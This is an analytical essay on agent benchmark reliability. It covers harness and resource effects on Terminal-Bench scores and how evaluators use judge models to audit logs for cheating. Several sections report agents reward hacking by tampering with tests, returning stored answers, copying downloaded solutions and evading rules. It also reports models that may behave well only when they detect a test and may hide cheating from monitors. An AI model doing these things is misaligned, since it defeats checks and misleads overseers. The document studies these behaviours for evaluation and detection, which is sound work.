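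## Public leaderboards, and the effect of time, token and machine limits

Public leaderboards hold many results for the same model in different harnesses. The best-known example is on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Gorinova and colleagues list nine of its entries for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Code, the model developer's own harness, scored 58.0%, and another harness, ForgeCode, scored 79.8%. This 22-point gap is wider than most differences in the controlled experiments, but the leaderboard comparison is not controlled, because the teams chose what to submit and how to run it.

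### Why the spread is weak evidence

A team can try many versions of its harness and submit the one that scores best, so luck may account for part of its score. The entries have error margins of 2 to 3 points. If these are 95% intervals, the best of ten equally good versions would score about 2 points too high. This luck therefore explains little of the spread between entries.

Tuning can have a larger effect, because the tasks are public and a developer can see where a harness fails. *Harness Performance on Terminal-Bench* describes ForgeCode features such as simpler tool descriptions and a required review before the agent submits. These would probably help with other work too. But the article warns that a harness tuned for 89 tasks may do worse on the next task, and the score alone can't show whether it would.

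Some entries broke the rules. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) reports that the maintainers withheld a top score from OB-1, an agent by OpenBlock Labs, because the company had allowed 30 minutes for every task when most had a 5-minute limit. OB-1 regained first place after a rerun with the correct limits. Terminal-Bench later removed an OB-1 entry because the agent's program contained encrypted solutions. It also removed Pilot, an agent by QuantFlow that came with a copy of the tests. QuantFlow said the copy was included by accident.

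The dispute over ForgeCode's entry is smaller. In several runs, the agent downloaded a solution from the internet and copied it into its own instructions file. The maintainers changed the scores of those runs to zero. ForgeCode's score with Opus 4.6 fell from 81.8% in April 2026 to 79.8%, a difference of about nine of 445 runs (at five runs per task). If the rescoring caused that drop, the copying the maintainers found accounts for little of ForgeCode's lead. Teams must now submit the trajectories of all passing runs, and an AI judge checks them for reward hacking.

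### Repairs to the tasks changed which harness was better

Faulty tasks also distorted the comparison. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that found problems in 28 of the 89 tasks. The most common problem was a mismatch between the instructions and the tests. Other tasks relied on software or websites that had since changed, or allowed too little time or memory even for the reference solution. Terminal-Bench 2.1, released in May 2026, contains the repaired tasks. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists scores on both versions.

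| Model | Vendor's harness, 2.0 → 2.1 | Terminus 2, 2.0 → 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% → 70.1% | 62.9% → 63.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.0% → 77.3% | 55.1% → 54.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 57.8% → 66.1% | 37.8% → 36.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.3% → 67.1% | 63.0% → 70.7% |

Opus 4.6 scored 5 points lower in Claude Code than in Terminus 2 on the original tasks, and 6 points higher on the repaired ones. According to Buchanan and colleagues, Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, found that Claude Code crashed because the original containers lacked a software package. Z.ai's repairs to the environments raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%, before any change to the instructions.

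Claude Code therefore placed last among the nine entries partly because of flaws in the benchmark. ForgeCode isn't on the 2.1 board, so we don't know how much the repairs would have raised its score. If its score had stayed at 79.8%, its lead over Claude Code would be about 10 points instead of 22.

The maintainers' own runs on version 2.1 are better evidence, because one team ran each of six models in two harnesses. Each model's two scores differed by 0.4 to 8.1 points. Gemini 3 Pro had the largest gap, scoring higher in Terminus 2 than in Google's own harness. GPT-5.4 also had a sizable gap, as the table shows.

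Terminal-Bench has since moved to harder tasks, with 74 in version 3.0 and 66 in version 4.0. On version 4.1, the newest that Snorkel AI lists, Copilot Fusion leads with 71.2%, followed by Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 with 65.8% each. For version 4.0, Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists 23 models once each, most of them in their developers' harnesses, so the board is more useful for choosing a product than for measuring the effect of a harness.

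### General and specialised harnesses

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, from researchers at Princeton, is closer to an experiment because it tests each model in several harnesses on the same infrastructure. Donahue (2026), in *The Harness Moves the Score*, collected 64 pairs of results for the same model in different harnesses, mostly from this leaderboard. The median gap within a pair was 15.6 points. Donahue classed 36 of the pairs as comparing a harness made for the benchmark with a general one, and the specialised harness scored higher in 34 of them. The widest gap was for OpenAI's o4-mini at low reasoning effort, on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The model scored 6% in the leaderboard's general harness and 54% in SWE-agent, which is designed for the kind of code repair this benchmark tests.

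The data don't support Donahue's general claim that the harness accounts for 30% to 50% of the score where such a comparison is possible. For the pairs taken from SWE-bench's own results, Donahue compared each model's best harness with its worst, which makes the typical gap look larger than it is. The general harness may also have been a poor one. Even the minimal mini-SWE-agent matched Claude Code in Liu and Han's experiment, so a simple harness doesn't necessarily lower the score by 48 points.

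The division into general and specialised harnesses is also unclear. Donahue counts CORE-Agent as specialised in one analysis and as generic in another. On CORE-Bench Hard, a set of 45 tasks about reproducing scientific results, Opus 4.5 scored 42.2% in CORE-Agent and 77.8% in Claude Code, a difference of 16 tasks. If CORE-Agent is specialised, as its name suggests, then a general coding product did much better than a specialised harness. The leaderboard shows that an unsuitable harness can greatly lower a model's score, but it is less clear that specialising the harness solves the problem.

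### Should a leaderboard publish a single number?

GPT-5.5 has at least three scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1. OpenAI reports 88.0%, while Anthropic measured about 81% in mini-SWE-agent, according to R&D World (2026). The benchmark's maintainers measured 83.4% in Codex. These scores span about 7 points, which is more than the gap between many models ranked next to each other.

In a June 2026 position paper, Gorinova and colleagues argue that such scores are under-specified, because developers present them as properties of the model although the harness, the environment and the effort setting also contribute. They propose that leaderboards require every submission to state the model, the harness version, the dataset version and a code that identifies the exact environment. They also propose that each submission include at least one ablation, which here means changing something other than the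 model and comparing the result with a fixed baseline.

The metadata would cost almost nothing and would help to explain why GPT-5.5 has three scores. The ablation is a weaker proposal. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a second full evaluation of Opus 5.5 would cost about $4,700, and a team could vary something that hardly matters. Separate ablations also wouldn't make two entries comparable, because the effect of a harness differs between models. Requiring every model to also run in one common harness would help more.

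There is also a good case for keeping a single headline number, because customers use the whole system and need to know its overall performance. Gorinova and colleagues agree, and compare such scores to integration tests, which software developers use alongside tests of individual parts. A headline measure fixed in advance also limits selective reporting. If a leaderboard published ten numbers for each model, every company could advertise its best result.

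A single number is usually enough to separate agents whose scores differ widely. When Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on versions 2.0 and 2.1, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.958, and no agent moved by more than three places. Comparisons between agents with similar scores are less reliable, and can be affected by how a leaderboard selects its headline scores. Epoch AI's Terminal-Bench table lists only the best harness for each model, which favours models that many teams have submitted. Opus 4.6 had nine chances at a high score, while some models had only one.

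### Memory and processor limits

Scores can change even when the model, the harness and the tasks stay the same. A container has two memory settings, the amount reserved for it and the limit at which the system shuts it down. If both have the same value, a brief spike in memory use can end a run that was going well. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that such infrastructure errors caused up to 6% of tasks to fail in the company's own Terminal-Bench 2.0 runs, and that most of these errors were unrelated to the model's ability.

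Anthropic then ran one Claude model in one harness under six resource settings. The strictest enforced the recommended processor and memory limits exactly, and the most generous had no limits.

| Resources | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Change in pass rate from the strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Up to 3 times that amount | 2.1% | within noise |
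| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points |

Fewer crashes can't explain the whole gain. Between the 3× setting and no limit, infrastructure errors fell by 1.6 points while the pass rate rose by almost 4 points. Even if every run that no longer crashed had passed, those runs would account for less than half of the rise. Anthropic's explanation is that agents with more memory can use approaches that would otherwise fail, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

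Memory limits can favour one model over another. In a task on fitting a Bayesian network, some models begin by installing a standard set of data science packages, which uses up the memory before they have written any code. Other models write the mathematics themselves and stay within the limit. Both approaches work under a generous limit, so the choice of limit partly determines which model scores higher.

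The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran each of 227 problems ten times and found that providing five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points. It advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the settings are documented and matched. That threshold is sensible for Terminal-Bench, but a benchmark that involves compiling large programs for hours may need a higher one.

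Gorinova and colleagues cite a similar finding by the company AI21. In more than 200,000 SWE-bench runs, AI21 found that container resources, run scheduling and random seeds all materially changed the pass rate of the same model in the same harness. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured the effect of chance alone, using 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two harnesses. The pass rate from one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which attempt they used.

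Internet access can affect scores more than memory or chance. Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own models, restricted access to the internet and to the projects' later history on SWE-bench Pro. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The restrictions widened the gap between the two models from 12 points to 19.

### Time limits and the gap between harnesses

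Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of the failed runs in their Terminal-Bench 2.1 data ended at the time limit. The share ranged from 18% in Gemini CLI to 68% in Claude Code. To find out how much the limit mattered, they gave a subset of agents up to 32 times as much time.

With the normal limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus 2. The extra time closed this gap, and for GPT-5.4 mini it reduced a gap of about 30 points to 5. GPT-5.4 could therefore solve about as many tasks in Terminus 2 as in Codex, but needed longer. It would be a mistake to read the 20-point gap as a difference in what the agents can do, although speed still matters to someone who is waiting for the result or paying for the machine.

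How much an agent can do within a time limit also depends on things it doesn't control, such as how quickly the provider's servers respond. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because of traffic, though it hasn't measured the effect. A limit on tokens avoids this problem but favours models that write less.

For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers first ran the tasks with far more resources than needed, then looked for a setting that wouldn't affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which the strongest models rarely reach. Fable 5 was 0.6 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol on version 3.0 and is 7 points ahead on version 4.0. The longer limit may have contributed, but the maintainers also revised about 20 tasks and removed eight, including two that models had refused to do.

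### A worked example of a timeout

Suppose an agent is rebuilding a program with 50 equally weighted features. It finishes six an hour and has eight hours, so when time runs out it still needs 20 minutes to finish the program.

| State at eight hours | Strict score | Passes at 0.95? | Graded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 features work | 0 | yes | 0.96 |
| 50 features work (an agent 4% faster) | 1 | yes | 1 |
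| 48 features written, but the program doesn't compile | 0 | no | 0 |

A 4% difference in speed can separate failure from success under the strict rule, but it changes the graded score by only 0.04. Partial credit helps the agent only if the program works when the run ends. An agent stopped halfway through changing a function that every feature uses can score zero under either rule.

An agent's score can depend on whether it knows its deadline. Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has disclosed the time limit to agents. An agent that knows its limit can save a working version before a risky change and stop adding features in time to test the program. These precautions protect most of the credit under a graded rule. But a pass-or-fail rule gives no credit for a working but incomplete program, so the agent may do better by taking risks to finish.

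A run that times out can still pass, even under a strict rule. Terminal-Bench grades whatever the agent has produced by the time limit, and Buchanan and colleagues found that 11.8% of the timed-out runs they analysed had passed. In the runs that passed, the agents had presumably finished the task and were still checking or polishing their work.

### Token budgets and reasoning effort

Token limits can also change a ranking. Buchanan and colleagues plotted how many tasks each agent solved as its token budget grew. GLM 5.1 solved a large share with a small budget, while GPT-5.4 needed many more tokens to reach a high total, so a tight budget would favour GLM 5.1. Part of that advantage may come from the harness, because GLM 5.1 ran in Claude Code and GPT-5.4 in Terminus 2.

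A limit on the length of each response can also lower a model's score. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on Terminal-Bench 4.0, more than any other model on the board, but passed only 12.4% of its runs. The maintainers report that it struggled to stay within the maximum response length, and that they hadn't enabled a setting that allows longer responses, so its score may understate what it can do.

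Many models also have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much they think before they act. On OSWorld 2.0, the benchmark of computer-use tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 44.3% at maximum effort and 36.9% at high effort, a difference of about eight tasks out of 108. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Opus 5.5 leads Opus 5 by 11 points, but Opus 5.5 ran at maximum effort and Opus 5 at a lower setting, so some of that lead may come from the setting rather than the newer model.

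Evaluators can't always correct for this. Epoch AI points out that some harnesses set or adjust the effort level themselves, in ways outsiders can't see or change. More effort also isn't always better, because it takes time. Buchanan and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" setting in both harnesses, which probably made timeouts more frequent in Terminus 2.

### Crashed and unfinished runs

Benchmarks differ in how they treat unfinished runs. A timeout counts as a failure on CropChat but not necessarily on Terminal-Bench. Vrdoljak and colleagues reran the runs that reached a limit.

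Crashes raise the same problem, because the evaluator has to decide whether to count them. Suppose 20 of an agent's 100 runs crash, and it passes 48 of the other 80. Its pass rate is 60% if the evaluator leaves out the crashed runs and 48% if they count as failures. Repeating the crashed runs could give a result in between. If they were on difficult tasks that the agent passes only 20% of the time, the repeats would add four passes and bring the pass rate to 52%.

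The number of crashes in this example is realistic. For their analysis of failures, Buchanan and colleagues left out runs that ended because of infrastructure problems, such as login errors, interrupted connections and crashed containers. These made up about 27% of all runs. Leaving them out is fair if crashes happen at random, but long runs have more time to crash and are often on difficult tasks.

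The cause of the crash also matters. If an agent loses its connection to the model through no fault of its own, the evaluator should repeat the run. If the agent starts a program that needs more memory than the task allows, it is at least partly responsible for the crash. Anthropic found that most tasks that crashed under its strictest limits would have failed anyway. Excluding 5.8% of runs, all of which would have failed, would raise a 60% pass rate to 63.7%, a larger gain than the 3-point gaps that Anthropic tells readers to distrust.

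## Reading trajectories: methods, findings and reliability

To decide whether an agent caused a crash, an evaluator has to look at the run's trajectory, or log. The same applies to telling an honest pass from a cheat, or a hard task from a broken one. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* calls pass rates useful but warns that they can flatten important details when used alone. (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.)

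Reading every log by hand is impractical. The log of a 100-round run can be 200,000 tokens long, or roughly 150,000 words, which takes ten hours to read at 250 words a minute. SWE-Marathon has 1,300 runs, and reading that many logs of this length would take a full-time reader about seven years. Evaluators therefore leave most of the reading to programs and language models.

### How evaluators work through thousands of logs

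*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a method based on the practice of UK AISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), METR and other groups. The method starts with a question, such as why an agent scored unexpectedly badly, and moves from simple counts to a judge model that labels every run.

The counts include tokens, errors, repeated tool calls and the reasons runs ended. In SWE-Marathon, Desai and colleagues looked for stretches in which an agent repeated exactly the same tool call. One agent in the Terminus 2 harness made the same call 877 times in a row. In Claude Code, the pass rate was 41.9% for runs with the shortest stretches and 3.2% for runs with the longest. This doesn't prove that repetition causes failure, because an agent that is already stuck is likely to repeat itself.

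Counts also mean different things on different tasks. When agents had to move an AI model's code from one framework to another, failed runs used a median of 9.0 million tokens and successful ones 2.2 million. On a task about matching protein networks, token use differed little, with medians of 19.5 million for failed runs and 18.5 million for successful ones. Even single commands need care to classify, because a command like `cat` can display a file or write one. Yang and colleagues therefore used the full text of each command when they classified what agents did on ProgramBench.

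Next, someone reads a sample of the logs. Dubois and colleagues suggest starting with the runs most likely to reveal a problem, such as passes in suspiciously few steps, near misses, runs that hit a limit, and tasks that the same agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails. The evaluator then lists the types of failure found. Each type needs a definition and examples of what does and doesn't belong to it, and the list should include an "other" category for unexpected failures.

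A judge model then applies the list to every run. In their worked example, Dubois and colleagues wanted to know how often agents refused to attempt cybersecurity tasks. They first searched the logs for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but the agents refused in too many different ways for this to work. A judge model did better once they made its role clearer. Before that, it sometimes carried on with the task in the log instead of grading the log.

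Judges also sometimes report things that aren't in the log, so the guide recommends asking them for an explanation and the relevant passages before the verdict. Very long logs may need to be split into parts, because models tend to miss things in the middle of a long text. But a judge given only one part can't detect when an agent contradicts something it did hours earlier.

Giving the judge the intended solution also helps. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three models review each log. The models receive a list of known ways to cheat on the benchmark, the original score and, where one exists, the intended solution. CAISI found that including the solution made the system more reliable at spotting shortcuts.

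Finally, people check a sample of the labels, and the evaluator acts on the results. If a tool was missing, the evaluator should repair the task and rerun every agent on it. If an agent cheated, its run should score zero. Evaluators need to examine passing runs as well as failures. Otherwise they will correct unfair failures but miss undeserved passes, so every correction will raise the scores.

Before releasing a task, Desai and colleagues typically try it on strong agents three times and read the logs to tell whether failures come from a lack of ability or from faults in the task. Another agent searches for ways to cheat. The project's records list 12 exploits that its maintainers found and closed in this way before release.

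### Docent and Inspect Scout

Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* presents Docent as a platform that analyses logs after an evaluation and explains which failures or faults in the environment caused the results. Users can ask questions in plain language, such as why an agent fails on Terminal-Bench. To measure how common a behaviour is, they turn a vague idea like "cheating" into a detailed procedure that a judge model can apply. They can also label individual runs themselves.

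Docent can also save an analysis as a Python script that others can read, edit and rerun. Transluce used such a script to investigate why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex did worse on Terminal-Bench than GPT-5 Codex. The method compares a failed run with successful runs on the same task, then checks whether avoiding the failure helped the successful runs succeed. This check matters because a mistake that also appears in successful runs can't fully explain why the other run failed.

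UK AISI and Meridian Labs built the other tool, Inspect Scout, which is open source. According to UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, it analyses logs with scanners, which are functions that take part of a log and return a result. A scanner can search for fixed patterns or ask a model a question. Ready-made scanners look for refusals, signs that a model knows it is being tested, and attempts to use tools that aren't available.

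Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* lists support for logs from Claude Code and several other systems, for logs too long for the judge's context window, and for checking scanners against human labels. The Inspect framework can also record a scanner's verdict in the log as an additional score, so an evaluator could publish pass rates with and without the flagged runs. Writing a good scanner is harder than writing a simple one. Meridian Labs gives an example that asks a single yes-or-no question about reward hacking, and warns readers that it isn't a good prompt.

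Judging costs more than the length of a log suggests. In the 100-round example, the agent's model reads about 10 million tokens, 50 times as many as a judge that reads the log once, but most of the agent's input is repeated text, which providers discount heavily. *Running scans*, part of the instructions for METR's evaluation platform, notes that scanners rarely reuse a prompt, so they benefit less from this discount. If repeated text costs a tenth of the normal price, one judge adds about 17% to the cost of the agent's input, and nine judges would cost more than the run itself.

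Outsiders can use these tools only if a benchmark publishes its logs. Desai and colleagues have published the SWE-Marathon trajectories and the labels from their audit of cheating, so anyone can repeat the analysis with a different judge. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard has also published its logs. However, a log can reveal solutions, which may then end up in the training data of later models. CAISI raises this concern about published solutions and suggests sharing them only on request.

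### SWE-Marathon's audit for cheating

Desai and colleagues audited all 1,300 runs with the help of a judge model. The audit covered each run's log, submitted files and verifier output. The judge gave each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score near 0 means honest work. A score of 0.3 marks the first exploit-like action, such as opening a solution file or drafting a way to bypass the tests. A score of 0.85 or above means the submitted work contains a deliberate attempt to fool the verifier.

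By these cut-offs, 179 runs (13.8%) included at least an attempted exploit and 132 (10.2%) submitted one. The exact cut-offs make little difference, since only 47 runs scored between 0.3 and 0.85. The exploits included tampering with the tests or the tools that run them, passing the work to an existing program that the rules forbid, and returning stored answers. They tended to use between 5% and 45% as many tokens as honest runs on the same task.

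| Model | Runs | Attempted an exploit | Submitted one | Share that submitted one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 200 | 57 | 52 | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 200 | 55 | 44 | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | 16 | 12 | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100 | 10 | 9 | 9.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 200 | 17 | 11 | 5.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 100 | 4 | 2 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 9 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 200 | 10 | 1 | 0.5% |
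| MiniMax M2.7 | 100 | 1 | 0 | 0.0% |

The models differed in how often they attempted an exploit and how often they then submitted it. GPT-5.5 submitted an exploit in 52 of the 57 runs where it attempted one. The two Claude models did so in two of 19, so they usually looked at a shortcut but left it out of the final work. A strict score gives all of these runs a zero.

The gap between GPT-5.5 and the Claude models is far too large to be chance, but the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is only about one standard error. In a separate analysis of failed runs on ten of the tasks, reward hacking accounted for 57% of GPT-5.5's failures in Terminus 2 and 24% in Codex, so 26% is not a fixed property of the model.

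None of the 132 submitted exploits earned any reward, which is good evidence that the defences work against recognisable exploits. If these 132 are typical, the true success rate is probably below about 2%. However, the judge could see the verifier's output, which makes an exploit easy to recognise if the verifier flagged it but makes it look like a legitimate solution if it passed. The audit would be more convincing if the judge had scored the runs without knowing which ones passed.

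### Why did the runs fail?

For the separate analysis, GPT-5.5 read the logs of failed runs and gave each run a main label from a list of 14, along with six yes-or-no flags for problems such as tool errors. A fixed rule then reduced the labels and flags to five causes, and any sign of cheating overrode the main label.

| Cause | What happened | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty implementation | the code was wrong or incomplete | 219 | 41.6% |
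| Timeout | the agent ran out of time without a clean submission | 165 | 31.4% |
| Reward hacking | the agent tried to fool the verifier | 81 | 15.4% |
| Early stopping | the agent gave up or submitted too soon | 40 | 7.6% |
| Poor self-checking | the agent's own tests missed the fault | 21 | 4.0% |

These 526 runs remained after Desai and colleagues excluded 141 crashes and 79 unclear cases from 746 failures. Leaving out the crashes makes sense in an analysis of agents' mistakes, because the harness or the environment failed before the agent did anything. But crashes made up 19% of all the failures, more than reward hacking did, so they also matter to anyone who wants to know why a benchmark produces zeros.

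The 746 failures come from ten tasks, which at 65 runs each account for only 650 of the 1,300 audited runs. The analysis must therefore include runs outside the audited set, perhaps earlier attempts that were later repeated. None of the ten tasks involves building a complete product such as a chat service, so the shares may not hold for the whole benchmark.

A bigger problem is that each run gets only one cause. GPT-5.5 flagged weak checking in 524 of the 526 runs, but the table counts poor self-checking as the cause of only 21. The share could therefore be 4.0% or 99.6%, depending on whether runs are counted by assigned cause or by flag. Neither figure is very informative, because any agent that unknowingly submits faulty work has failed to find the fault. Flagging passing runs in the same way would show whether weak checking is more common in failures.

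In one run, Opus 4.7 built a C compiler and submitted it near the end of its time with 778 of 780 visible tests passing. Desai and colleagues count this as early stopping, but faulty implementation or a shortage of time would also be reasonable labels. Allowing several causes for each run would remove the need to choose one. The judge already records some of this information, flagging tool or workflow errors in 58% of runs and incorrect assumptions in 44%.

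### What logs reveal about low and high scores

Timeouts seem more common in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, where they ended 79% of the failed runs that Li and colleagues analysed. Part of the difference comes from that benchmark's much shorter time limit. The two studies also classify failures differently. Li and colleagues sort runs by how they ended, while Desai and colleagues give timeouts the lowest priority among their categories. A run that used the wrong method until time ran out may therefore count as a timeout for Li and colleagues but as a faulty implementation for Desai and colleagues.

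The analysis by Li and colleagues also appears to leave out some of the best agents. It covers 660 failed runs, but the full results contain 732. The difference of 72 equals the combined failures of Grok 4.5, which came first, and one of the two GPT models that tied for second. If those two agents were left out, the 79% describes the weaker agents better than the strongest ones.

Only 3% of the failures came from errors in the harness. In the remaining 124 runs (19%), the agent stopped by itself. Combining these logs with graded scores shows that models can stop at very different stages of the work. When Kimi K2.7 Code stopped before passing, its average score was 0.51, or about half of the work by the grader's measure, so it may need better checks before it submits. Kimi K2.6 averaged only 0.11 and seems to give up on tasks that it has barely started.

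The ProgramBench logs help explain why GPT-5.4 made so few calls. It typically wrote nearly all its code in a single step, and in 39.5% of runs it never changed an existing file. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed files about 18 times per run. A developer would try to improve these two models in different ways, even though their strict scores are the same.

Reading the logs can also show that a score measures something other than ability. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard used a language model to help inspect its logs and found agents that searched for the benchmark online instead of solving the task, which could lead to an undeserved pass. In flight-booking tasks, some agents misused credit cards. Dubois and colleagues cite another case from the same project, in which an agent got stuck on a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep automated programs out of a website. This could cause a failure that reflects the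 website more than the agent.

Some faults are harder to notice. AgentHarm, a benchmark that tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, had error messages that displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark", from which an agent could infer that it was being tested. According to Dubois and colleagues, this was discovered only later. A score alone would not have revealed it, because an agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test gets the same score as one that always behaves well.

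The effect of such discoveries on the average score varies. CAISI found that cheating led to a successful solution in at least 0.3% of its logs on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and at least 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. The agents had searched for published walkthroughs or newer versions of the code. Cases this rare barely change a pass rate, though cheating may have been more common than these figures show.

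### Nine judges on the same runs

Cheating was far more common when Yang and colleagues ran four models on ProgramBench with internet access. They told the agents not to look for the original program's source code. Three copies each of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then read the commands from each run, and a run counted as cheating if at least five of these nine judges found a violation.

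The panel flagged 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT-5 mini. For the first three models, the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of tasks. Their overall agreement was 0.57 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure like Cohen's kappa for more than two judges. Yang and colleagues concluded that reliable detection was not yet possible.

The disagreement rate alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because nine judges will often disagree even if each is quite accurate. If each judge had an independent 9% chance of being wrong about a run, at least one would dissent on 57% of runs, but the majority would be wrong on fewer than one in 1,000.

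The judges' mistakes aren't independent. If they were, a 5–4 vote would occur about once in 200 tasks, but the votes on Opus 4.6 were often close. Close votes tend to come from cases where the rule is unclear. In one run, Sonnet 4.6 read the source code of third-party libraries already on the computer. Five judges called this cheating, and four didn't, because the code wasn't from the program being rebuilt. In another run, it read the public documentation of the program's own package online, which four judges called cheating and five didn't.

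Adding more judges won't settle such cases, because people could reasonably disagree about them too. A more precise rule would help, but Yang and colleagues found it hard to write one. More capable models kept finding ways around the instructions, such as downloading the source code through a package manager instead of directly from GitHub. The researchers eventually blocked internet access, which prevents this kind of cheating without anyone having to define it.

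### Do the judges agree with people?

Checking whether judges are right requires comparing their verdicts with careful human labels. Dubois and colleagues did this for their refusal judge on 400 runs. The judge's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged runs that were real refusals with the share of real refusals it flagged, was 0.998. This score implies about one mistake in 400. When choosing between four categories of refusal, the judge was right 99.0% of the time, or wrong on about four runs.

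This result is impressive, but the question is fairly easy. An agent that refuses usually makes it obvious, and Dubois and colleagues considered the matter objective enough for one researcher to label the runs alone. They revised the definition of an indirect refusal after studying these results and compared the judge with the same labels again, so any improvement could partly reflect a better fit to those 400 runs. A test on new logs would avoid this problem. The guide names GPT-5 as the judge in one sentence and Claude Sonnet 4 in the next, so it isn't clear which model achieved the score.

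Results can be much worse on harder questions, as LH-Bench showed. Dubois and colleagues cite METR research that found judges promising at detecting explicit signs of reward hacking, but less so at detecting subtle ones. A judge's accuracy on refusals is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy on cheating.

Desai and colleagues don't report a comparison with human labels for either analysis, but their results allow a partial check on false alarms. Across 400 runs by Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and MiniMax M2.7, the judge flagged only two submitted exploits. Even if both were mistakes, the false alarm rate on those runs would probably be below 2%. False alarms could explain GPT-5.5's 26% only if the judge were much more likely to misread that model's logs.

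We know less about the exploits that the judge missed. If a judge misses a share *fn* of real exploits and wrongly flags a share *fp* of honest runs, the true rate is

(flagged rate − *fp*) / (1 − *fn* − *fp*)

With 10.2% of runs flagged, a false alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 30%, the true rate would be 13.3%. People must check many runs to estimate the miss rate, *fn*, because exploits are rare among unflagged runs. If they checked 100 unflagged runs at random and found no exploits, up to about 3% of all unflagged runs could still contain one. Among the 1,168 runs below SWE-Marathon's upper cut-off, that would be about 35 missed exploits, over a quarter as many as the judge flagged.

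Evaluators can label runs more efficiently by concentrating on those with middling suspicion scores or split votes. But they also need to label some runs that no judge flagged, and the labelers shouldn't know what the judges decided.

### Judges and their own model family

Dubois and colleagues warn that judges sometimes favour their own output or that of similar models, and can also prefer longer answers. They recommend measuring these biases on the data in question, because their size varies. One way is to have judges from two model families label the same runs. The invented figures below show the share of runs each judge flags as cheating.

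| | Runs by family A | Runs by family B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge from family A | 10% | 24% |
| Judge from family B | 18% | 20% |

Both judges flag family B more often, so its models probably cheat more. But the gap is 14 points according to A's judge and only 2 points according to B's. If both judges treated the two families alike, they should find roughly the same gap. The results can't show which judge is more accurate, or whether both are biased, so human labels are still needed.

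In the SWE-Marathon failure analysis, GPT-5.5 was the only judge and was also one of the models under review. It gave its own runs in Terminus 2 the highest share of reward hacking of any agent, so favouritism can't explain that result. It might still have flagged fewer of its own runs than another judge would have, in which case the true share is higher. The ProgramBench panel is better protected against such bias, because a majority takes five votes and no more than three judges come from one family. Those three could still decide a close vote, and close votes were the most open to interpretation.

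### Exploits that leave no trace

Judges can find only what appears in the log. A model may remember a program's source code from its training and reproduce it as if it had worked out the behaviour itself. It may also guess from the instructions which benchmark it is facing and what the hidden tests probably check. Desai and colleagues give a third example, in which an agent fits its code to the visible tests without saying so. Each step looks like ordinary programming, so they treat their 10.2% as a lower bound.

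A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals that it is cheating. In one SWE-Marathon run, the agent decided that completing the task honestly was infeasible and wrote out a plan to fool the verifier instead. Judges can't rely on finding such evidence. Desai and colleagues cite research which found that monitoring reasoning and actions catches cheating that tests miss, but works less well once developers train models against the monitor. The model may then learn to cheat without writing about it.

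Other methods can catch some of what the logs don't show. Hidden tests that combine features, as in SpecBench, can expose code that fits only the visible tests, whatever the agent wrote about it. Requiring a different programming language, as Yang and colleagues did in one experiment, makes it harder to copy remembered code. The Claude Opus models scored lower under that rule, possibly because they had been copying some code from memory, but they may have been less skilled in the required languages.
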